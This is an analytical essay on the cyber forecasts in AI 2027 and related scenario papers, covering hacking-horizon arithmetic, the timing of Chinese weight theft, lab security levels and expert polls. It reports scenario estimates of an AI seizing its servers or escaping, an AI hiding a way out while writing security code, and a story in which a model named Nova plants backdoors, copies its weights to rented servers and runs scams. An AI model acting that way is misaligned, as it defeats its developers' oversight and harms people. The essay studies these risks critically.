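The August 2027 calculation starts from a horizon of 400 hours for a team of five, or 2,000 hours of human work. That equals 250 hackers working an eight-hour day, or 10 hackers working 200 hours each, about a month of long days. Dean's other figures for OpenBrain match the same calculation, with some rounding. The December 2027 horizon is a million hours of work, equal to 125,000 hackers for a day or 5,000 for a month.

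The calculation treats two different success rates as if they were the same. A hacking horizon is based on the AI succeeding at half of the jobs, but Dean defines top-hacker-equivalents by success at 95 percent of them, and models generally manage much shorter jobs when they have to be reliable. If the jobs OpenBrain's AI could do with 95 percent success were a tenth as long as those it could do with 50 percent success (an invented ratio), it would replace 25 hackers for a day in August 2027, a tenth of the number in the table.

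The calculation also treats people and time as interchangeable. Five people working for ten weeks can learn how a network behaves and wait for an administrator to log in. However good they are, 250 people can't do that in a day, though they could search 250 programs for flaws. Dean points out that teams recruit the best hackers first, so each addition is weaker, and that having more time has its own advantages. But large teams gain from specialisation and working in parallel. He doesn't know how to weigh these effects and assumes that they cancel out.

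The largest figures don't correspond to any work people have done. A 200,000-hour job would keep five professionals busy for about a hundred years, with each working 2,000 hours a year. Nobody has a set of such jobs to test whether an AI can complete half of them, so the December figure is best read as "far beyond any human team".

### Why the 2027 dates depend on AI research

After 2026, the calculation uses the AI research multiplier instead of Cybench. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish but excludes progress from adding computing power, which *AI 2027* puts at about half of the total.

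The multiplier is a speed, so it may seem an odd guide to how well a model hacks. Dean uses it as a sign of general ability. A model has to be very capable to speed up research 25-fold, and he assumes that hacking ability rises closely along with it. He gives no formula, but his figures for OpenBrain from December 2026 onwards fit a simple one:

hacking horizon ≈ 5 hours × (multiplier ÷ 2)^1.7

In April 2027 the multiplier is 5, or 2.5 times its value in December 2026. Raising 2.5 to the power of 1.7 gives about 4.7, so the horizon grows by that factor, to 24 hours. The formula gives about 370 hours for August and 194,000 for December, compared with 400 and 200,000 in the table. Every tenfold rise in the multiplier makes the horizon about 50 times as long.

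The formula also gives a rough idea of Agent-2's ability when officials first see it. In January 2027 it can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research, which corresponds to a horizon of about 10 hours. That fits "a little worse than the best human hackers" if the job takes a day or two. It falls far short of a typical operation by a leading state, which RAND assumed would take 100 people a year. At 2,000 hours per person, such an operation takes 200,000 hours of work, or 40,000 hours for a team of five. OpenBrain's models reach that horizon only around November 2027. In February, Agent-2 could greatly speed up parts of a state's operation, but a single copy would be unlikely to complete all of it.

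The multiplier comes from the team's forecast of automated AI research. They expected a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer but faster and more cheaply, in March 2027. They based this partly on measurements by the organisation METR of how long a coding task AI can handle. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In the story, an AI that can do every part of AI research better than people follows in August 2027, when the hacking horizon reaches 400 hours. Superintelligence follows in December, when the horizon reaches 200,000 hours.

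Without this speedup in AI research, the dates would be years later. The forecast has the hacking horizon growing about 5.5-fold a year on average in 2025 and 2026. At that pace, it would reach 400 hours in mid-2029 and 200,000 hours in early 2033. The hacking forecast for 2027 therefore adds rather little to the forecast of automated research. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for a superhuman coder later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. By Dean's method, the dates for the later hacking milestones should have moved with them.

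The doubtful steps in the Cybench conversion hardly matter by the end of the scenario. The horizon grows 500-fold between August and December 2027, so an error of a factor of five would shift a date by about one month. Without an intelligence explosion, growth would be slower, and that factor of five would become one of the most important numbers in the forecast.

The multiplier is probably a reasonable guide to hacking for a while, since both AI research and hacking require a model to read large amounts of code and keep a long project on course. But a shortage of computing power holds back research much more than hacking. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed in March 2027, but this only quadruples its algorithmic progress, largely because experiments need scarce chips. Hacking mostly requires a target and patience,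 so it could advance well ahead of the multiplier.

Hacking ability could also fall behind AI research ability. Defenders would have good models too, which they could use to fix security flaws before anyone exploited them. Dean expects that during 2028 both countries will approach a limit that favours defence. A model trained to do AI research may also be poor at some things intruders need to do, such as deceiving an employee by phone or understanding a power station's controls.

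The figures for 2025 and 2026 don't help settle the exponent. In 2025 the multiplier hardly rises above 1 while the horizon grows fivefold, which would require an exponent of about 7.5. The 2026 figures would require about 4.2. Carrying 4.2 forward would give a horizon of well over 200 hours in April 2027, compared with Dean's 24. His exponent of 1.7 is therefore cautious compared with the previous two years, but the Cybench trend gives no particular reason to choose it.

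### Sabotage and loss of control

Dean also uses the hacking horizon to estimate how much the United States and China could slow each other's AI research with cyberattacks, and how likely an AI would be to seize its own servers, or escape from them, if it tried.

| Estimate | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American attacks slow DeepCent by | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
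| Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OpenBrain's AI could take over some of its servers | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| OpenBrain's AI could take over a whole cluster | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenBrain's AI could copy itself out | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

The sabotage begins in 2026 with small attempts to corrupt the other side's training data. In 2027 both countries try to stay hidden at first, because a lasting bug can spoil months of work, but later they care less about being noticed. DeepCent avoids worse damage by isolating its computers and keeping its staff in separate groups.

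Dean measures a slowdown as the share of the rival's multiplier that the attacks prevent, but his worked example doesn't match his table. He says OpenBrain's multiplier in August 2027 is 25 and would have been 27.78 without Chinese attacks, a loss of 10 percent. The table lists 10 percent for American attacks and only 3 percent for Chinese ones.

The size of the lead needed for serious sabotage comes from an online session in January 2025 with ten participants, 90 percent of whom responded. The organisers asked how long the American AI's hacking horizon would have to be, if China's were one day, for sabotage to win the United States at least an extra month of lead within three months. The group answered about 23 days, which Dean reads as a lead of between 10 and 50 times. OpenBrain's horizon is four times as long as DeepCent's in August 2027 but 50 times as long in December, when it reaches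 200,000 hours against 4,000. This is why the slowdown jumps from 10 to 40 percent in four months.

The same ten people supplied the thresholds for loss of control. They considered an AI doing research in a data centre at the fourth of RAND's five security levels. According to the poll, it could take over its own server at a horizon of about 271 days and escape at about 303 days. Dean rounds both to a year, or 3,000 hours, which implies eight-hour days. OpenBrain passes that mark around October 2027. Using 24-hour days would more than double the threshold for taking over a server, but the horizon is growing so fast by then that the date would move by only about two weeks.

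With only ten participants, figures like 271 and 303 don't mean much. If these are ordinary averages, one participant who answered "ten years" would have raised the result by about a year. None of the participants had seen an AI with a horizon anywhere near that long, and people who attend a session on AI security may well be more worried than other experts. The answers show that a group of interested people thought the threshold was closer to a year than to a week, but they can't support a distinction between August and October.

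The takeover and escape percentages assume that the AI makes an attempt, and they are consistent with what the safety team finds in the story. Agent-2 might well survive outside OpenBrain in early 2027, but if it tried to escape by itself, it would have only about a 1 percent chance of succeeding.

Dean lowers the poll's implied chances to allow for better security at the end of 2027. DeepCent's horizon that December would imply a 50 percent chance of escape, which he cuts to 10 percent because the data centre has by then reached the highest security level. He doesn't go lower because the AI works inside the building, where it could notice mistakes in how people set up the defences. It might also be writing most of the security code by then, and could hide a way out. In the story, Agent-4 has had that job at OpenBrain since September.

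## April 2025: how AI 2027 dated the theft of model weights

The theft in *AI 2027* relies on Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years, so the date depends mostly on when China's leaders decide that a model is worth the risk. They consider stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026, but wait and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. That date is only as plausible as their reasons for waiting, which depend on how fast OpenBrain improves its security.

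### Agent-1 or something better

In AI 2027, Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50 percent in early 2026. China could gain nearly all of that speedup by copying one file, whereas a year earlier the worst thing the company could lose was its training methods. OpenBrain has about 3,000 people and typical security for a technology company of that size. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland assign about 5 percent of the staff, or some 150 people, to security. The security staff are highly capable, but the company mostly won't let them adopt rules that would slow research down.

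In AI 2027, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence already steals algorithmic secrets all the time. Stealing the weights is much more complex, and the agencies think they can do it "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders can therefore steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain being out of reach by then.

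In AI 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research in January 2027, and the company keeps the model in-house. Only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials know everything it can do. Several of them are spies, often coerced by China, for example through family members who still live there. In February, the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but China acts before these can help. With insiders' help, its operatives copy the weights in under two hours, choosing speed over secrecy, and OpenBrain notices the transfer. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it waited too long and hadn't put enough effort into infiltrating the right places.

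The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they have little effect because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a single site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

DeepCent first uses Agent-2 to get its awkward mixture of chips working together, and within about a month it runs them almost as efficiently as the Americans run theirs. But the theft narrows the gap only briefly. By Dean's figures, OpenBrain's AI research multiplier is 1.33 times DeepCent's in December 2026, 1.25 times in April 2027, 2.5 times in August and five times in December. Even with a good model, DeepCent has too few chips to keep up. In August it is two months behind instead of six, partly because its last spy passed on the design of Agent-3.

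### When waiting pays

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when a state should use a means of attack that it may lose by using. Each year the state learns how much is at stake and decides whether to act. "Stealth" (S) is the chance that the means of attack will still work next year if the state uses it now. "Persistence" (P) is the same chance if the state leaves it alone. The state picks a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. The value of the means of attack is then

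V = Pr × G ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr × w(P − S)]

where Pr is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w discounts next year's gains, typically to 0.9 of this year's.

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes, persistence is 0.8, and the attack never works twice, so stealth is zero. If the stakes run from 1 to 6, the state should act on a roll of 3 or higher, according to the formula. If the stakes instead double with each face, from 1 to 32, it should act only on a 5 or 6. Waiting for one of those rolls has a value of 15.4, compared with 10.5 for acting straight away.

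Waiting therefore makes sense when carrying out an attack reveals it, when the opportunity would last if unused, and when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. China's position in the story fits the first and third conditions well, but the second is more doubtful. Software flaws can last for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the known flaws in two web browsers. But spies may not keep their access as long at a company that is tightening its security.

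In *AI 2027*, the stakes rise with each new model instead of varying at random, so a simpler calculation is enough. China should wait if the gain from a later theft, multiplied by its chance of success, is greater than the same product for a theft today. Agent-1 speeds up research by 50 percent and Agent-2 by 200 percent. If China has an 80 percent chance (an invented figure) of stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026, the expected gain from acting then is 0.8 × 50, or 40 percentage points of research speed.

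| Chance of stealing Agent-2 later | Expected gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 points | Wait |
| 40% | 80 points | Wait |
| 20% | 40 points | No difference |
| 10% | 20 points | Steal Agent-1 |

China should wait unless it expects its chance of success to fall to a quarter of what it is now. An improved Agent-1 doubles the speed of research by January 2027. Compared with that version, the chance would only have to fall by half.

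The calculation leaves out the benefit to China of having Agent-1 sooner. That benefit is small, because Dean has DeepCent reaching a multiplier of 1.5 by December 2026 anyway. A copy of Agent-1 stolen in the summer would be ahead of China's own models for about six months.

OpenBrain also sells access to Agent-1, so Chinese researchers might get some of the benefit just by paying for it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, but doubts that other models are worth as much. If anyone can download a model only a couple of months behind the best, stolen weights add little. He also thinks that weights alone usually reveal few of a company's methods, unless the model learned those methods in training, for instance from internal documents. Agent-2 might be such a model,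 since OpenBrain retrains it every day.

The reasoning that made a good case for passing up Agent-1 also favours passing up Agent-2, which weakens the case for the February date. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 3 in January to 5 in April and 10 in June, which takes the gain from 200 points to 400 and then 900. Waiting until April is better if China keeps more than half of its chance of success, and waiting until June is better if it keeps more than 22 percent. The President's new requirements might well cut the chance by that much, and Chinese leaders couldn't have known how good Agent-3 would be or that it would arrive in March. But a theft in December 2026 or May 2027 would have been about as easy to justify, and if research speeds up later than in the scenario, the best time for a theft moves later too.

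### Protecting weights and protecting secrets

Dean rates the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, using RAND's five levels. A company is at a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking them in under two months. For secrets, it has to stop the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte (less than a page of text) of the 10 most valuable kilobytes of ideas from the past month.

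| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

OpenBrain stays at security level 2 through 2025 because so many employees handle the weights in their daily work. Dean assumes about 1,000 do so at the leading American companies. He also thinks these companies have little reason to secure their models while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gives away models nearly as good. In 2026 the American lead becomes worth protecting, and OpenBrain reaches level 3 mainly by restricting fast connections out of its data centres. It then moves to level 4 in response to the theft.

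In AI 2027, getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months with the government's full support. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that the measures for level 5 might take about five years. AI that does much of the security work could explain some of the difference, but then reaching level 5 depends on the same intelligence explosion as the hacking forecast.

The levels don't explain why China thinks it has only one chance. At level 3, a company can't reliably stop even a standard operation by a leading state, let alone a top-priority one. On this scale, OpenBrain is open to theft for all of 2025 and 2026. If China steals nothing in that time, either it prefers to wait or Dean's levels are too pessimistic.

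Secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are small and employees carry them in their heads. In the scenario's May 2027, after officials conclude that the weights are safe, OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies.

Dean starts by assuming that 0.5 percent of staff with access are leaking to China, roughly the rate he gives for spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each person independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is 39 percent in a group of 100, 63 percent in a group of 200 (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63), and nearly 100 percent in a group of 2,000. The ten people in Dean's January 2025 poll put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 carefully chosen researchers at 51 percent for an American project and 32 percent for a Chinese one.

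Limiting access to 100 people helps a lot, but OpenBrain would also need some luck, or the wiretaps that catch the last spy in August. Dean gives two dates for reaching level 5 security for secrets. His table lists December 2027, but his explanation gives 2028, after another three to six months of work. The later date seems more plausible.

### Three terabytes or ten

After the theft, OpenBrain's best defence is to limit how much data can leave its data centres. Data centres that train a model together have to exchange weights quickly, so the company can't use the simplest robust fix, which is to close every fast connection. It keeps the links it needs for training and adds monitoring and encryption. By May 2027 it has closed enough of its other fast connections that, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, another theft like the first would take more than three months. They concede that this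 doesn't guarantee safety against a top-priority operation by a state, and American intelligence agencies are confident only that they would detect such an operation in advance.

The three months depend on the size of the file. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, so removing it in three months means moving about 3.3 terabytes a month. Under the same limit, China would need 27 days to steal the Agent-2 file, which is about 3 terabytes.

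Dean, however, puts the leading model at 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 terabytes in April 2027, before and after the theft. Under this limit, an 8-terabyte file would take 73 days to remove and pass his two-month test, but a 3-terabyte file would fall well short of it. To protect the smaller file for two months, OpenBrain would have to restrict outgoing data to 1.5 terabytes a month, less than half the current limit.

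Both sizes could be right if the stolen file is a compressed version. Dean assumes one byte for each learned number, but a model will often run nearly as well with less. If OpenBrain can shrink the file, a thief may be able to as well. The limit would then have to be strict enough to stop the smallest version worth stealing, and nobody knows in advance how small that is.

### The workshop polls

Dean supports the security forecast with polls of people who attended sessions on AI security. The larger poll took place in November 2024 at a workshop at FAR.Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Of the 30 participants, 27 answered.

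| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will reach level 5 for its weights voluntarily, without legal pressure and government help | 17 (63%) | 5 | 5 |
| If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole AI project could reach level 5 in under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 | 15 |

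The 78 percent is the share of participants who thought a theft was more likely than not. It isn't the probability of a theft, since someone who put the chance at 55 percent would have been counted the same as someone who put it at 95 percent.

With 27 answers, the margins of error are also wide. If the participants were a random sample of security experts, the share of all such experts who agreed with the first statement would probably be between 59 and 89 percent. For the second statement the range is 44 to 78 percent, so there might not be a majority. But the participants weren't a random sample. People who spend a Saturday planning for attacks on AI companies probably know and worry more about the subject than most security professionals.

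The poll is decent evidence that people who worked on the problem commonly expected a theft by 2030, and that Kokotajlo and his colleagues weren't being eccentric when they put one in their story. It provides almost no evidence for the date of February 2027. If the chance of a theft by the end of 2029 were 60 percent, with the same risk in each of the 61 months from December 2024, the risk would be 1.5 percent a month and about 33 percent by the end of February 2027. The poll's statement is also broader than the event in the story, because it covers any state and any leading model. A Russian theft of a model that did nothing for AI research would count.

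The ten people polled in January 2025 also gave a 47 percent chance that the American government would learn within a month of a theft of weights in 2027, and a 41.5 percent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would reach level 5 before 2028. Dean raised both estimates to suit the scenario's fast progress, so in the forecast the government finds out within four weeks and OpenBrain reaches level 5 at the end of 2027. This is a reasonable way to keep the story consistent, but it means the poll answers aren't independent support for it.

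### Would China steal only once?

One reader objected that it was naive to expect China to steal weights only once or twice. In the story, China already has insiders and knows how OpenBrain builds its models. The reader added that China could use distillation, training a model to imitate the outputs of another. China couldn't have distilled Agent-2 or Agent-3 through a public service because OpenBrain releases neither, though it does release a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027.

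A member of the *AI 2027* team largely accepted the objection. He found it very plausible that China would go on to steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and said that whether to include a second theft had been a toss-up when they wrote the story. They settled on one mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second attempt harder and slower to prepare, and because China had less to gain when it was only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027.

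The first reason is good, but the second doesn't fit Dean's numbers very well. Two months is a long time in August 2027, when OpenBrain's research is moving 2.5 times as fast as DeepCent's. The second reason works better as a point about preparation, because if a theft takes three months to arrange and carry out, the stolen model may be out of date when it arrives.

One person who commented on a draft of the story, but didn't write any of it, guessed that China would steal again. He thought it would take at least the skills that Agent-3 or Agent-4 had gained from reinforcement learning, and probably the full weights too. He had lost some faith in limits on outgoing data, because companies were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and because distillation might pack much of a model's ability into a smaller file. He still thought a single theft was possible. OpenBrain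 builds only three main models before its security becomes really good, so even two thefts would mean that most of them had been stolen.

Some history supports the reader's view. Axelrod and Iliev describe years of Chinese army espionage against American defence and industrial targets. Alert victims often discovered it, but it continued because many targets hadn't kept their defences up to date. Banerjee allows that a thief might get only "one chance" at an AI company, but says many chances wouldn't surprise him, because security is hard. A theft that nobody notices also provokes no response, and the ten people in the January poll thought it slightly more likely than not that the American government would take at least a month to find out.

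If China can steal more than once, the date of the first theft changes too. In the earlier example, China expected 40 points from stealing Agent-1, or 120 from waiting for a 60 percent chance of stealing Agent-2. If it steals Agent-1 and then tries for Agent-2 as well, it does better than by waiting as long as its chance of the second theft is above 40 percent, because 40 + 0.4 × 200 = 120. So China should steal Agent-1 in 2026 and try for Agent-2 later, unless OpenBrain's response to the first theft lowers China's chance of the second by at least 20 percentage points. Anyone who agrees with the reader that China would get several chances should therefore expect the first theft before February 2027.

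## Cyber assumptions in other scenarios and strategy papers of 2025 and 2026

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published in the same month as *AI 2027*, suggests that China's thefts from American AI companies may have started years before 2027. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies AI and national security. During an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. For the new report, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former state hackers, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

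The public cases they cite don't include a theft of weights. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted data on its cloud servers, and the Google employee Ding took trade secrets. The only evidence that weights were stolen comes from unnamed insiders who were already worried about security. They probably knew that a thief could get in, but didn't necessarily know whether one had.

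If the insiders were right, *AI 2027* is wrong to have China expect only one chance, because each theft left the labs open to another. Their claim raises the same doubt as Andreessen's claim about nightly downloads, because Chinese companies' public models still trailed American ones.

Harris and Harris also describe a possible future theft, which national security professionals told them was a very real possibility. China sees that an American lab is getting close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, and then sabotages the lab in ways it can deny while China's own leading companies finish the work. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of chips holds DeepCent back after the theft. Sabotage could make up for that shortage, but only if it did very large damage. By Dean's figures for August 2027, China would need to cut OpenBrain's research speed by 60 percent to draw level, and he expects a cut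 of 3 percent.

Harris and Harris give no date for this sequence, but they say many people in Silicon Valley thought AI was less than a year from automating most software engineering. Since secure data centres take years to build, they wanted construction to start almost at once.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the same weak security could also keep the peace. They expect a state that sees a rival heading for AI dominance to disable the rival's project before it finishes. If every state knows this, none should try to gain dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

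"Superintelligence Strategy" gives an example of an escalation ladder that begins with spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings. The next step is to covertly steal weights, spoil training runs, or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants follow, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't date any of these steps, because they think MAIM already described the world in 2025. In their account, a bid for dominance would set off an attack, especially a bid made through an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without people. They imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

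None of this requires AI that can hack. A zero-day in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, they write. Sabotage is also easy to hide, since training runs often have unpredictable results even without interference.

Weight theft fits oddly on the ladder because it doesn't slow the victim down and it leaves two states close to superintelligence instead of one. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep weights away from terrorists, which seems to conflict with leaving the labs open to Chinese intelligence. A lab at the fourth level of RAND's scale could meet both aims, since it could stop criminals and still be vulnerable to a leading state's top-priority operation, but it would have to deliberately stop short of the fifth level. Hendrycks and colleagues do favour agreements not to fortify the largest data centres, while Harris and Harris want the United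 States to build the most secure ones it can.

Cyberattacks alone probably couldn't stop an intelligence explosion. In Dean's forecast, American attacks cut DeepCent's research speed by 40 percent in December 2027, but its algorithmic progress is still about 200 times faster than it would be without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that nobody can defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground takes three to five times as long. This is a fair reply, but it makes the deterrent depend on a willingness to bomb another nuclear power's territory, which is a much less believable threat than planting a hidden software fault.

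### Models that leak in use

A thief may be able to steal a model's weights without breaking into the company's systems. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report on weights, says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. After decades of trial and error, cryptographers can be confident that using a key 100 million times won't reveal it, but AI companies have nothing comparable. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

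The essay also treats distillation as a partial reconstruction of the weights. This is a loose description, since the imitating model has different weights and only behaves like the original. The difference may not matter much to a competitor who wants a good model cheaply. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by distilling OpenAI's o1.

So a model becomes exposed when a company releases it, whatever the year. The company could avoid this by keeping the model to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, but it would lose the income.

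AI Frontiers is more hopeful about insiders. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and the government might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. But Nevo points out that most lab work doesn't require read access to the full weights, so the strictest rules need apply only to small groups. If Nevo is right, a company could sharply cut the number of staff who handle weights without moving everyone into a bunker.

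### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

"Arms race", one of the five stories in *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is the closest match to *AI 2027*. In the second half of 2026, the leading American company shows the National Security Council a model that has independently found zero-days in widely used software. As in *AI 2027*, China puts off stealing the weights because it expects to get only one realistic attempt. In early 2027, an insider helps it steal the weights of several models.

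Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the Centre input or feedback, so the two stories shouldn't count as independent forecasts of a theft in early 2027.

The Centre adds a useful complication. China fears that the stolen models were trained on poisoned data, so it won't put them directly into military systems and uses them only to speed up the training of its own. Stolen weights are worth less to a thief who can't trust them, and an American lab might lower their value further by encouraging the suspicion.

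In the story, the United States and China also sabotage each other, but this deters neither of them. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI project and delays it by a month. China attacks the grids near American data centres, whose backup generators limit the damage. The attacks are too weak to stop either project, but they make both governments more afraid. Five months later China demands a pause in military AI, the United States refuses because it can't verify one, and China then invades or blockades Taiwan, depending on the ending. Hendrycks and colleagues hope MAIM would prevent roughly this kind of escalation.

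"Plateau" has a wave of AI hacking without model theft or superintelligence. In late 2027 an American company lets anyone download the weights of a model that can find obscure software flaws. The model has built-in protections against retraining it for harmful uses, but a research group breaks them that December. Criminals then run so many copies of the altered model that the attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments, even though individual attacks aren't very clever. In "Take-off", downloadable models also increase cybercrime during 2027, but most organisations cope because they have adopted AI defences. The difference seems to be mainly preparation, since few people in "Plateau" act on the company's warnings.

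The third kind of cyber event is a model stealing itself. In "Diplomacy", a model called Nova plants backdoors in its developer's systems while helping engineers improve their security. Months later, in late 2027, a user presses another copy of Nova to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. That copy finds one of the backdoors and copies its weights to rented servers. The copies make about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the company and the American military shut them down. This kind of escape only requires a model to treat its developer's restrictions as an obstacle to its task, even if it has no long-term plan to rebel.

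In the same story, attackers fail to steal weights in 2032 but blackmail two researchers into revealing training methods. The Centre for Future Generations thus agrees with Aschenbrenner and Dean that secrets are harder to protect than weights. It gives numerical projections for computing power and the automation of AI research, but none for hacking. It assigns months to events to make the stories concrete, so the months are not very reliable as predictions.

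### The British government's scenarios for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK's Government Office for Science, contains five stories that civil servants use to test whether a policy would work in several possible futures. The office therefore gives no probabilities and leaves out any new British policy. For its first scenarios, in 2023, it took two extreme outcomes for each of five major uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Staff removed the implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition keeps the method, with six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5.

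AI outperforms experts at cybersecurity by 2030 in all five scenarios, including the two in which progress slows after 2028. The office's reason is that a computer can check the results automatically, which makes training easier. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more varies a great deal:

| Scenario | AI capability | Breadth of access | Security | Result for attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
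| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | Defence generally keeps pace |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | Attack generally moves ahead |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | Defence limits most large-scale threats |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | Serious misuse continues |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | A small lead could leave a rival defenceless |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier are the most informative scenarios to compare, because AI is equally capable in both. In Slow Burn, defenders use it to find and fix flaws and to write new software with far fewer of them. In Open Frontier, downloadable models are nearly as good as the best private ones, anyone can remove their safeguards, and AI can run hacking campaigns lasting weeks. The office in effect assumes that who has the models matters more than how good they are. That's plausible for crime, but defenders can download the same models, and the scenario doesn't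 show why they would benefit less than attackers. The security score is also hard to interpret because it combines misuse by people with AI escaping control, which is the main reason Take-Off scores 1.

The Government Office for Science's dates look cautious. The office cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI can complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a month of human work, about 167 hours, by spring 2028. The office's scenarios of continued progress have AI doing month-long tasks by 2030. The office warns against simply extending METR's figures, which cover tidy software tasks at partial reliability. Still, preparing for expert-level AI hacking only in 2030 would mean assuming that progress slows.

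### Plan A and its guarded data centres

*AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is the AI Futures Project's second long story, after *AI 2027*. It was published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that several "Mythos moments" in the late 2020s convince the American government that it is losing control. The name comes from Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that completed Cybench. Alexander doesn't define a Mythos moment or say how many it would take, so the forecast is loose.

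The plan makes a stronger assumption about defence. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause development once AI is as capable as the best human experts, and keep it in data centres it can't escape even if it tries. AI from other companies and countries monitors everything it does, guards search people for storage devices, and outside connections are so slow that copying the weights would take decades. Astral Codex Ten says none of this would contain a true superintelligence.

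If "decades" means 20 years and the file is 10 terabytes, the size of Agent-3, the connection can carry roughly 16 kilobytes a second, about one-eightieth of OpenBrain's limit in May 2027. At four bytes per token, that is about 4,000 tokens a second for the whole building. A research site could manage with that, but a site selling AI to the public could not, unless its models were vastly larger. Since the plan also has AI doing most office jobs, the centres that serve customers would need other protection.

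Theft of algorithmic secrets would matter much less under Kokotajlo's plan. Its four principles include total research transparency, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If labs publish their methods, China has little reason to blackmail researchers for them. But any group with hidden chips can use the methods too. The team estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a cheater using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

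### Timing, and attack against defence

| Work | Cyber event | Date or trigger | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Harris | China copies a model, then sabotages the lab | A US lab nears superintelligence | Interviews |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | States sabotage a rival's AI project | A bid for dominance | Comparison with nuclear deterrence |
| AI Frontiers | Outsiders extract or imitate a model | Its release online | Expert opinion and earlier cases |
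| Centre for Future Generations, "Arms race" | China steals weights | Early 2027 | No calculation |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau" | Hacking wave from a downloadable model | December 2027 | No calculation |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Diplomacy" | A model copies itself out | Late 2027 | No calculation |
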